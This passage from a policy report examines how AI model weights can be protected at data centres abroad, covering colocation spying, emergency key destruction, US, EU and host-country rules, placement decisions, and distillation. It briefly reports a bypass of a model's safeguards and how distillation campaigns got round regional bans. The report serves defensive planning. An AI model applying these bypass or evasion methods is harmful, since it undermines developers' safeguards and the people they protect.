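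The UAE is considering underground data centres. Rock would protect the servers well, but they would still need cooling, power and cables from the surface, so a strike there could stop the service without reaching the servers. For most inference, a second site in another country, outside the range of the same missiles, is a cheaper protection. It can take over if it has enough spare chips.

### Other tenants

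Many companies rent space for their servers instead of building their own data centre. In this arrangement, called colocation, each tenant brings its own machines and the landlord supplies power, cooling and network connections. According to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026), colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Even Amazon relies on local landlords. ICTbusiness reports that the Bahraini telephone company Batelco runs one of the two sites that Iran hit in July.

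Shah and Feldman warn that an American company's servers may be inches from those of a Chinese tenant subject to China's intelligence laws, and that landlords rarely disclose their other tenants. Short-term contractors often replace parts, and one could hide a listening device near a rack or fit an altered component while keycards and cameras recorded only a routine visit. The cheap attacks on confidential computing require this kind of access.

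The article warns of a risk but gives no example of one tenant stealing another's weights. It also mentions flaws in virtualisation, the software that lets several customers share one computer. These flaws are more of a risk for shared cloud servers than for colocation, where each tenant normally has its own servers.

Tenants can pay for more separation, either a cage (a locked mesh enclosure around a group of racks) or a dedicated hall (a separate room for one tenant). Nobody seems to have measured how much spying either prevents, so the table relies on judgement here.

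| Arrangement | What it mainly prevents | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Open racks with locked doors | Casual access | Neighbours working inches away; weak locks |
| Cage | Neighbours touching the machines | Devices just outside the mesh; landlord's staff with keys; stray signals |
| Dedicated hall | Neighbours getting close | Landlord's staff; shared power, cooling and delivery areas |
| Dedicated building | Other tenants altogether | Contractors, suppliers and the host state |

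A cage is probably enough for an open-weight model with no private data. For closed weights or a ministry's adapter, a private hall is a better minimum, provided the tenant controls the locks, escorts every contractor and searches for hidden devices. The contract should require the landlord to name the other tenants and tell the tenant when they change.

### What happens to the weights

A missile can destroy a developer's local copy of the weights without giving anyone else a copy, and the developer can send a new one. The other events are more likely to leak the weights.

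| Event | Is the local copy lost? | Can the weights leak? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile or drone strike | Often | Only if someone recovers readable drives or reaches machines still running |
| Lawful order | No | Yes, if the operator has the key or can read the memory |
| Seizure with the power on | Yes, for the developer | Yes |
| Evacuation | Possibly | Yes, if staff leave running machines or unencrypted drives |
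| Spying by another tenant | No | Yes, perhaps unnoticed for months |

A strike on a data centre puts the weights at risk of theft in the days afterwards, when firefighters, soldiers and salvage crews enter a building with broken walls and cameras that no longer work. Encrypted drives still protect the weights stored on them, and ordinary server memory loses its contents within seconds or minutes of a power cut.

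In an evacuation, staff may have an hour to leave and no time to remove thousands of drives. When the Afghan government fell in 2021, the Taliban reportedly captured American devices that held biometric data. A data centre left running on generators would be more valuable to its captors, because its models would still be readable in memory.

### Emergency key destruction

The fastest way to make a site's files useless is to destroy the encryption key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, and without it, a terabyte of encrypted weights is meaningless. A full procedure has four steps:

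1. The site stores every model and adapter in encrypted form, and keeps keys only in the memory of approved machines.
2. A command from abroad, a local switch or a timer that nobody has renewed sets off the procedure.
3. Each machine erases its key and overwrites the readable weights in memory.
4. The machine switches off.

The third step is quick because an accelerator that can write three terabytes a second can overwrite 80 gigabytes in about 0.03 seconds. Physical destruction is much slower. In 2001 the crew of an American spy plane, forced to land in China, attacked their equipment with an axe and hot coffee, but much of the secret material survived.

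The switch can be set to trigger easily because a false alarm does the developer little harm. If the site erases its copy of a one-terabyte model, the developer can resend the file in just over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

For a ministry's fine-tuned model, a false alarm could be a disaster if the site had the only key. The ministry can split a backup key into five shares, any three of which restore it, and give them to holders in different places. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing a share, the chance of losing three or more is about 0.1%. At least three shares should be outside the country, since a war could destroy all the local ones at once. The ministry also needs a copy of the encrypted model abroad in case the local file is destroyed.

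Destroying a key after a court order arrives may be a crime, and the local employee who did it would be the easiest person to arrest. The developer should agree with the host in advance on what triggers key destruction, and automate as many of those triggers as possible. Staff on site can keep a switch for destroying keys in a fire or armed attack, but someone outside the country should decide what to do about a disputed legal order.

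## What security rules have governments set for AI data centres abroad?

Few governments have set rules for protecting model weights at foreign sites, so developers and hosts mostly have to negotiate security terms themselves. The most detailed public standard comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. BIS published it in January 2025 but has never enforced it.

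### The American standard of January 2025

The standard is Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the US export regulations. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden administration plan for deciding which countries could import advanced AI chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, had the easiest access, while countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, had almost none. In the large group of countries between them, a data-centre operator could become a validated end user (VEU), a company the US government has approved in advance to receive chips on set conditions. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces those conditions in full.

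The strictest terms concern closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations), which few if any models had reached at the time. A VEU could store the weights of such models in an allied country, but in the middle group of countries it could store them only at a site owned or operated by a company from the United States or an allied country. Microsoft could therefore have held such weights in Jakarta. Telkomsigma, which ran the breached centre in Surabaya, could not have held them even if it had improved its defences, though it could have leased Microsoft the site. None of the terms measures the host state's own cyber defences.

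People in the middle group of countries could still use these models, because the rule did not restrict inference through an API (a fixed set of requests that outside software can make). A VEU could also fine-tune a controlled model in those countries, using up to a quarter of the operations used in its original training. A ministry's fine-tuning job would normally need a tiny fraction of that.

Every VEU data centre had to meet the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the programme that approves cloud services for US government agencies. That level consists of about 400 controls from a NIST catalogue. The supplement lists nine further controls, including round-the-clock guards, testers who try to break into the building, and a security operations centre, a team that watches for intrusions and responds to them. An outside assessor had to confirm compliance every year.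 The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have previously certified a High-level cloud provider.

An operator in Namibia or Albania would probably have to bring that assessor from the United States. This would be expensive, but the assessor would not depend on the local ministry for future work. FedRAMP High requires multi-factor authentication and prompt updates, so a competent audit should have caught the weaknesses reported in Surabaya and in Albania's document server. A yearly audit is less useful against spies who break in between audits, so the site depends on its security operations centre to catch them.

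Three further terms deal with the weights themselves:

1. The operator must store them on dedicated devices that hold no other organisation's data.
2. For every interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, the operator must work out how much output the legitimate work needs. It must then monitor the output and cap it at that rate.
3. If the weights could leave through an interface within six months at the permitted rate, the interface must be a narrow, well-defined API, for example one for inference or fine-tuning. The operator must review it thoroughly for ways to extract the model.

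Most busy services send more than the 63 kilobytes a second calculated earlier for a one-terabyte file, so in practice they would need the narrow API. Administrators could not keep an ordinary remote login that lets them copy files. The supplement does not specify whether the six months apply to the original file or to a compressed copy.

The table covers the other main terms. Its last column is an inference from the evidence on weakly defended states.

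| Term | What the operator must do | Difficulty in a weakly defended state |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Check everyone with unescorted access against US sanctions lists; exclude people who have worked for the government, army or intelligence service of an embargoed country; run a programme against insider threats | The sanctions lists are public, but a false employment history is hard to detect where records are poor |
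| Ownership | Show that no embargoed country has control or influence through owners, managers or finances; report stakes and debts | A state telephone company with Chinese loans would have to disclose them |
| Equipment | Stop depending on Chinese AI chips and advanced network equipment, and on suppliers that the US telecoms regulator lists as security risks | The operator may have to replace cheap Chinese network equipment and cameras |
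| Building | No windows in the server area; round-the-clock patrols, or a perimeter alarm with a response within 15 minutes | The site needs reliable guards |
| Tampering and seizure | Install mechanisms that detect and defeat tampering; have procedures to prevent seizure of the chips | No procedure will stop the host's own army |
| Chip reporting | Report the advanced chips at each facility every February and August, and account for losses, failures and resales | Fairly easy for an operator that controls its own stock |
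| Shipping | Keep a record of who holds the chips in transit; report theft or tampering within 30 days | Local hauliers and customs officers handle the chips |

Operators can leave stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever is lower, out of their ownership reports, but only if their shares trade mainly on an exchange in the United States or an allied country. A company listed in Jakarta would have to report even the smallest Chinese shareholding.

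Much of the supplement is about China. It would keep out a former Chinese official but could admit a technician who owes money to a local gang, because the NIST controls require staff screening but let the operator choose the criteria. Chip reports would not reveal the theft of a model, because copying it leaves every chip in place. The special terms for weights do not cover a ministry's adapter for an open-weight model, even if the ministry trained the adapter on tax records. Only the general security of the building and network would protect it. The standard is closer to SL3 than to SL4 on RAND's scale because it does not require confidential computing.

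### A standard in force on paper only

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace it. BIS would not enforce the rule until then, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). On 14 July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to issue a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

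However, BIS did not remove the text. CustomsMobile's copy, last checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still contains the whole supplement, including a 15 January 2026 deadline for sites holding controlled weights to meet the security terms. An operator that ignores the supplement currently risks no penalty under it, but a developer can still copy the supplement's terms into a contract, where they would bind the operator whatever BIS does.

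BIS still enforces some chip controls. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to that company's data centre in a third country. These controls restrict who can receive the hardware, but they protect weights only when BIS attaches security conditions to a licence.

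### Chip approvals for the Gulf

BIS attached conditions of this kind in November 2025, when the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42, an Emirati state-backed AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Just Security estimates that this is enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years.

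The department said it had set "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. Morgan Lewis reports that some Emirati companies built compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and chip diversion. G42 calls its system the Regulated Technology Environment. The conditions may well be strict, but public documents don't show whether they protect model weights or only prevent chip diversion. A developer considering placing a model with G42 would have to ask the company for the text.

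In July 2026 BIS dropped the need for a licence for many buyers in the UAE. Under its new rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, three groups can receive advanced chips licence-free:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

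Other companies in the UAE still need a licence. They can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. G42 and Core42 lose their place on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. They are supposed to become American companies by that date or apply again, though Morgan Lewis points out the rule does not define what becoming an American company means.

The rule sets no condition on the security of model weights. It does not mention Supplement No. 10, outside audits or limits on output. New applicants have to satisfy BIS about their "compliance capabilities and track record", which could include cybersecurity, but the text does not require BIS to consider it. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, also in the Federal Register, is more specific in requiring the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

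BIS justifies the change by citing the UAE's record as an ally and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024, and BIS says the country played a key role in the American campaign against Iran. BIS also argues that the UAE now has an effective system for controlling sensitive trade, and that an American export control officer stationed there works with local authorities to stop smuggling.

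Just Security's writers think the United States gave up a great deal and got little for it. They see no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concession on the country's relations with China or Russia. They also mention financial ties between President Trump's family and G42's royal owner. Licences had limited Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres, and those limits ended with the licences. The writers add that weights may become harder to protect from theft because the American government now has less information and legal authority in the Gulf.

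The two sides are partly arguing about different risks. An export control officer can check for smuggling by counting the chips in a warehouse, but that would not reveal a hacker copying a file. The critics have the better argument on weights, although it is easy to overstate, because Google and Microsoft have their own reasons to guard their models in Abu Dhabi and did so before the rule. The greater change is for G42, which could now host another company's model with no American security terms attached to new chips. The model's protection would then depend on the terms of the developer's contract.

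Morgan Lewis expects the rule to be the template for other Gulf or strategic partners, and Just Security expects Israel and Saudi Arabia to ask for the same treatment. BIS could make a yearly audit a condition of being on the approved list without bringing back licences for each shipment.

### The June 2026 directive

The Commerce Department had used export law very differently a month before the UAE rule. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was essentially Mythos with added safeguards for public use. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company had 90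 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS has regularly used such letters for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) finds the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

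Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and judged the bypass minor. It said the method amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws, and had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official blamed the company's response to the problem, saying it had been unwilling to address the government's concerns. The government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so outsiders can't tell how serious the bypass was.

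Two weeks later, on 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to bring the controls back.

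### Whether remote access is an export

The directive depended on a disputed reading of the law. A user in Toronto who sends a question to a model in Virginia receives an answer, but no copy of the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the directive treated this kind of access as a controlled release. The directive relied on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on another that lets BIS demand a licence where goods or technology might reach foreign military intelligence.

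Mayer Brown's lawyers think the second power had some factual basis, because the models could reportedly find and exploit software flaws. But they know of no precedent for applying it to every foreigner regardless of country. BIS had also taken the opposite view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. In them, it said that using software in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

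Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would expressly give BIS this power. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reports that it was still before Congress on 30 July. Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued for the bill by saying that existing law does not explicitly address remote access. The bill is good evidence that many legislators thought BIS lacked the power, but it doesn't settle the question, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already has.

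The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that Legion dropped the case once access returned. The case might have settled the question, but it apparently ended without a ruling, so the department can use the same argument again.

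At a data centre abroad, nearly every user and technician is a foreign national, so an order like this could stop the whole service. Good security would not have helped, because the directive set no security standard that a site could meet. An operator could prepare by recording its users' nationalities, and HSF Kramer found that Anthropic had changed its privacy policy to allow this. Privacy laws in some host countries may make these records hard to keep.

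### The November 2026 chip rule

BIS (2026) presented a new rule as a way to stop customers from getting round chip controls by renting computers in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Because the control applies to the chips, BIS may not have to argue that renting a computer is itself an export.

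The new control partly addresses criticism of the UAE rule. Under the July rule, a place on the approved list does not override controls on how buyers use the chips, so G42 would presumably need a licence to serve large Chinese customers. The new control does not address the theft of weights.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. BIS cited the risk of diversion. Being on the list does not imply weak cyber defences, since Singapore's are among the strongest in Asia. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale.

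BIS can attach security terms to a licence, as it did for the Gulf in 2025. It could now require a local operator in Indonesia to pass a FedRAMP-style audit before receiving chips. An American cloud company building nearby would not have to meet that requirement, even though Indonesian guards and technicians would probably work at both sites.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments between AI companies and the US government. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards cover rented sites abroad, the auditors could do some of the work that Supplement No. 10 set out for yearly assessors.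 A customer in the Gulf or Asia could ask its provider whether the audit will include the data centre that serves it.

### The European Union

The EU regulates the developer of a model more than the owner of the data centre. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026.

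The EU AI Act covers any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, and Article 55 does not limit "physical infrastructure" to buildings in Europe. So it seems that an American company that sells its model in France and keeps a copy in Kenya must protect the Kenyan copy to the same standard as one in Europe, though no court has tested this.

A code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives more detail on what "adequate" means. Companies that sign it must state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and non-state outside attackers. This standard is roughly RAND's SL3. The code's suggested measures include a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption in storage and transit, background checks, and limits on the output of interfaces. The register would be particularly useful for foreign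 sites, because a developer can't protect copies it has lost track of. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with Article 55.

A separate law, the NIS2 directive, covers data centres and cloud companies that operate in the EU. They have to manage their security risks and give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, with a fuller report within 72 hours. These deadlines start only when someone notices the intrusion, so a reporting rule like this would not have shortened the five years that spies spent in Bulgaria's state network.

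### Standards in the host countries

Gulf and Asian governments have general security rules for cloud services and critical systems. The rules below affect how a developer can run a site, although they were not written for model weights.

| Host | Rule | Effect on an AI data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Cloud security controls of 2020 | Required periodic vetting of staff, and reserved security jobs in local data centres for Saudi nationals |
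| UAE | Information assurance regulation, with 188 controls | Sets general security duties for government bodies and critical operators |
| Singapore | Guidelines for cloud services and data centres, 2025 | Voluntary, and concerned with outages as well as attacks |
| Malaysia | Cyber Security Act 2024 | Designated critical operators must assess risks every year and have an audit at least every two years |
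| India | Directions from the national response team, 2022 | Operators must report incidents within six hours and keep 180 days of logs in India |

Some of these duties would help a weight holder. An audit every two years is better than none, and India's six-hour limit is much shorter than the EU's. The required logs would help after a theft, although 180 days of records would not show how an intruder got in five years earlier.

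Other duties conflict with the controls a developer would want. Remote-only administration keeps local staff away from the weights, but the Saudi rule of 2020 put Saudi nationals in charge of security work at the site. If the regulator agreed, a developer could let them run the guards, cameras and network alarms while keeping the keys and administrator accounts in its home country. The logs India requires can contain details of users and their requests, and the authorities can demand them. For each request, the operator can log only the account, the time and the amount of data sent, and leave out the text.

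Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required anyone exporting or re-exporting American AI chips from the country to get a permit and give the government 30 days' notice. This helps the United States track hardware, but someone who copies a model can send it out of Malaysia without getting a permit or shipping any hardware.

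## Which models and workloads can be placed in which countries?

Current export rules mostly control who can buy chips, and leave developers and ministries to decide which models to run where. Brookings plans to publish a framework for these decisions by about May 2027. It expects the risks to vary with the company that runs the site, the work done there and how closely the host country's aims match US aims. Developers and ministries are already signing contracts, and the existing evidence is enough for a rough procedure now.

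### Four questions

A developer or ministry can ask these questions in order:

1. How much harm would a stolen copy do, and for how long?
2. Would remote access to a site in a better-defended country serve the users as well?
3. If not, who would run the local site?
4. What would that operator need from the host state?

If remote access would serve the users equally well, there is no need to place the model's weights in the country, and without a local copy they cannot be stolen from there.

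Small files can need protection for longer than the largest model. The harm from a stolen closed model fades as freely available models catch up with it, usually within months, but records of a diagnosis or a police investigation can embarrass someone for life. A hacking test becomes less dangerous once developers fix the software flaws it covers and users install the updates, while a biology protocol may stay dangerous indefinitely.

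With remote access, the model file stays at a distant site, and users send encrypted requests there and get replies. The site can be in a neighbouring region. For example, a ministry in Tirana could use a data centre in Frankfurt, about 1,300 kilometres away. The distance would add a delay of roughly 13 milliseconds, which is too short to notice even in conversation. Remote access is a poor substitute for local hosting where the law keeps data in the country, where the connection often fails, or where users could not cope if a foreign government cut them off.

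An operator's patching record and how quickly it notices a test theft are better evidence of its competence than its nationality. National index scores don't measure either.

How much an operator needs from the host state depends on the arrangement. Remote access requires little beyond a working cable and well-protected ministry accounts. A foreign cloud company with a local site also needs reliable guards, background checks, courts and electricity, and a government that will not seize the machines. A ministry-run centre needs all of this, and it also relies for updates, passwords and monitoring on a public service that intruders have been breaching.

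### Three workloads in three arrangements

The table assumes that the host country has weak cyber defences and that its government does not want to steal the model. The verdicts are judgements. If the government were hostile, neither kind of local site would be suitable for anything secret.

| Workload | Arrangement | Verdict | Conditions | Access controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier closed model | Remote access | Yes, by default | Notice before withdrawal, where obtainable; a tested fallback | Security keys for all accounts; usage limits; no route to the model file |
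| Frontier closed model | Local site run by a foreign cloud company | Only once free models have nearly caught up | Private hall; SL3 defences; testers cannot copy out a dummy file unnoticed | Keys held abroad; two administrators abroad approve each sensitive command; only listed processors get keys; the developer rechecks a sample of replies |
| Frontier closed model | Ministry-run centre | No | Reconsider when a free model matches it in every dangerous ability | None, because the ministry uses remote access |
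| Open-weight model fine-tuned on ministry records | Remote access | Yes, if the law allows it | A host with trustworthy courts, or a data embassy agreement | The ministry holds the keys; confidential computing keeps the operator out |
| Open-weight model fine-tuned on ministry records | Local site run by a foreign cloud company | Usually the best choice | Private hall; signed files; encrypted backup abroad | Two officials must approve any release of the adapter's key; operator staff cannot read the adapter |
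| Open-weight model fine-tuned on ministry records | Ministry-run centre | Only after passing an outside test | Prompt updates; monitoring day and night; few personal facts in the training data | Accounts separate from the office network; two people approve any export |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Remote access | Yes | A better-defended institute runs the tests and sends only scores | Named testers only; questions and transcripts stay at the institute |
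| Dangerous-capability tests | Local site run by a foreign cloud company | Public tests; private ones only in exceptional cases | The owner agrees to each private test and sends as few questions as possible | The owner holds the key and releases it only to attested machines |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Ministry-run centre | Public tests only | A partner tests the open-weight base elsewhere | Ordinary accounts; no private questions on site |

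For the closed model, the verdicts get stricter as the developer has less control. The fine-tuned model is different because the ministry owns the sensitive part, the adapter. Moving the adapter to Frankfurt makes theft less likely but exposes it to German and EU court orders. Using a competent operator inside the country avoids this trade-off, provided the operator's staff cannot read the adapter.

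An institute with weak defences loses little by receiving only test scores, apart from the chance to check how its partner got them. It can make up for this by watching a few harmless test runs or asking a second institute to repeat the work.

### Whether the risk is worth taking

A rough calculation can help with the hardest cell in the table, a closed model at a local site run by a foreign cloud company. The expected loss each year is

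extra chance of theft × months of lead left × harm per month

The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that hosting a model locally adds a 2% yearly chance of theft, and that each month a thief has a model better than any available for download causes $200 million in lost sales and harm from misuse. The expected loss is 2% × 4 × $200 million, or $16 million a year. If local hosting earns $10 million a year more than remote access, the developer should use remote access.

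| Change to the inputs | Expected loss per year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16 million | Remote |
| One month of lead left instead of four | $4 million | Local |
| Chance of theft 0.2% instead of 2% | $1.6 million | Local |
| Chance of theft 20% | $160 million | Remote |
| One theft in 100 also leads to a $100 billion disaster | $36 million | Remote |
| The developer counts only half the harm | $8 million | Local |
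| Remote access earns just as much | $16 million | Remote |

The chance of theft matters most because it is the least certain input. Almost no thefts of weights are on record, so a careful analyst could defend either 0.2% or 20%, a hundredfold difference in expected loss. With the other inputs unchanged, the developer would choose the local site only if it believed the chance was below 1.25%. A red-team test cannot measure the chance directly, but if the site misses a slow theft during the test, the developer has good reason to assume a high figure.

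If remote access earns as much as a local copy, it is the better choice however small the chance of theft, because the local copy adds risk for no gain. The difference in earnings is the easiest input to check, since the developer can let some users try both.

A developer that counts only its own losses may choose the local site even when the total harm exceeds the gain. Victims of a cyberattack carried out with a stolen model have no say in where the developer stored it. This is an argument for governments to set minimum rules.

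### Copying a model through its answers

Some critics would say that guarding the file is pointless if rivals can copy the model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI gave this argument official support in a September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of how these companies develop models.

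According to the advisory, the companies got round regional bans through resellers known as transfer stations, and spread requests over many providers so that none would see the whole pattern. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. These methods don't require a data centre in a weakly defended country.

The advisory is good evidence that distillation happened on a large scale, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed. It dates DeepSeek's collection for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet its list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so data collected after that may have gone into updated versions but could not have contributed to the original.

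Anthropic's figures raise a similar doubt. The company attributed exchanges with Claude to three Chinese companies: 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. Sokhansanj (2026) compares these figures in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* and concludes that nobody yet knows how much distillation adds to models near the frontier.

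Distillation probably saves a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from patchy evidence, that it can reduce the computing needed for a given level of broad ability several-fold, and by more for narrow skills. About four billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. At four bytes per token, that is about 16 gigabytes of text, which is smaller than many model files.

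The distilled copies of R1 performed worse than the original, and the smallest performed much worse. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind but worse elsewhere.

Distillation also leaves much of the training to be done. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at Zyphra, which distils models, describes the answers copied from another model as mostly a starting point. The large gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks that a computer can check and learns from its successes. A company needs its own chips and practice tasks to do this.

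Officials and critics disagree about how good distilled models are. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued that these models' abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking distillation. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes that the copies are always inferior, citing the hacking ability of Z.AI's GLM 5.1.

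Someone who steals a model's weights immediately has the whole model, including anything the developer's public service holds back. For example, a thief with Fable 5's weights could remove the model's safeguards and have the equivalent of Mythos 5, while a customer of the public service would always face those safeguards. Developers can also keep their best models private, which protects those models from distillation but not from theft.

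A thief could distil a stolen model better than a customer can. In its original form, distillation trains a new model on the probabilities the old one gives to every possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that public services do not reveal enough information for this. A thief with the weights can calculate all the probabilities, and the developer cannot stop them by closing an account.

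The objection is therefore partly right. Distillation helps rivals catch up and so reduces the months of lead in the calculation, but not to zero. Developers also have to defend remote access against distillation. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, sharing warnings between companies, and subtly altering answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could harm an innocent ministry that uses the model heavily, so the developer should contact a known government customer before degrading its service.

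### How long secrecy lasts

Even without distillation, open-weight models are close behind closed ones. The most recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), identifies when a public closed model first reached each open model's score. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the British government's AISI report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* separately estimate the gap in hacking ability. The American testing centre CAISI assessed both overall and hacking ability.

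| Source | Open-weight model | Overall gap | Gap in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days | – |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days | – |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (China) | – | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | – | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | About 6 months | About 4 months |

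The sources disagree about whether free models are further behind in hacking or in overall ability, so a developer should check each dangerous ability separately. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months for models released in most of 2025. All these figures compare public models. Developers have stronger private models, and stealing one would give a thief a longer lead.

For ordinary business, closed models' lead of a few months over open models is only moderately valuable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lead at 4.4 months and calculates that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Both kinds can do a task that takes a person less than eight hours. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that produced Anthropic's rapid growth.

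The lead matters more for security. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models without safeguards. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. If someone stole a stronger closed model on its release day, all defenders would lose that preparation time.

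That time may already be shorter than the table suggests. A November 2026 report by the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China cited an American developer's finding that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees estimate that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

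Secrecy therefore preserves a model's lead for months, and a developer can plan around that delay. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1's overall score 64 days after its release. If only overall score mattered, Anthropic could have allowed Fable 5.1 at less secure sites from early November. By Barry's measure of hacking ability, it would wait until March or April 2027. The later date is safer, and Anthropic should confirm it by testing a free model directly against Fable 5.1. In the meantime, local users who need the newest model can access it remotely.

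### Dependence on foreign models

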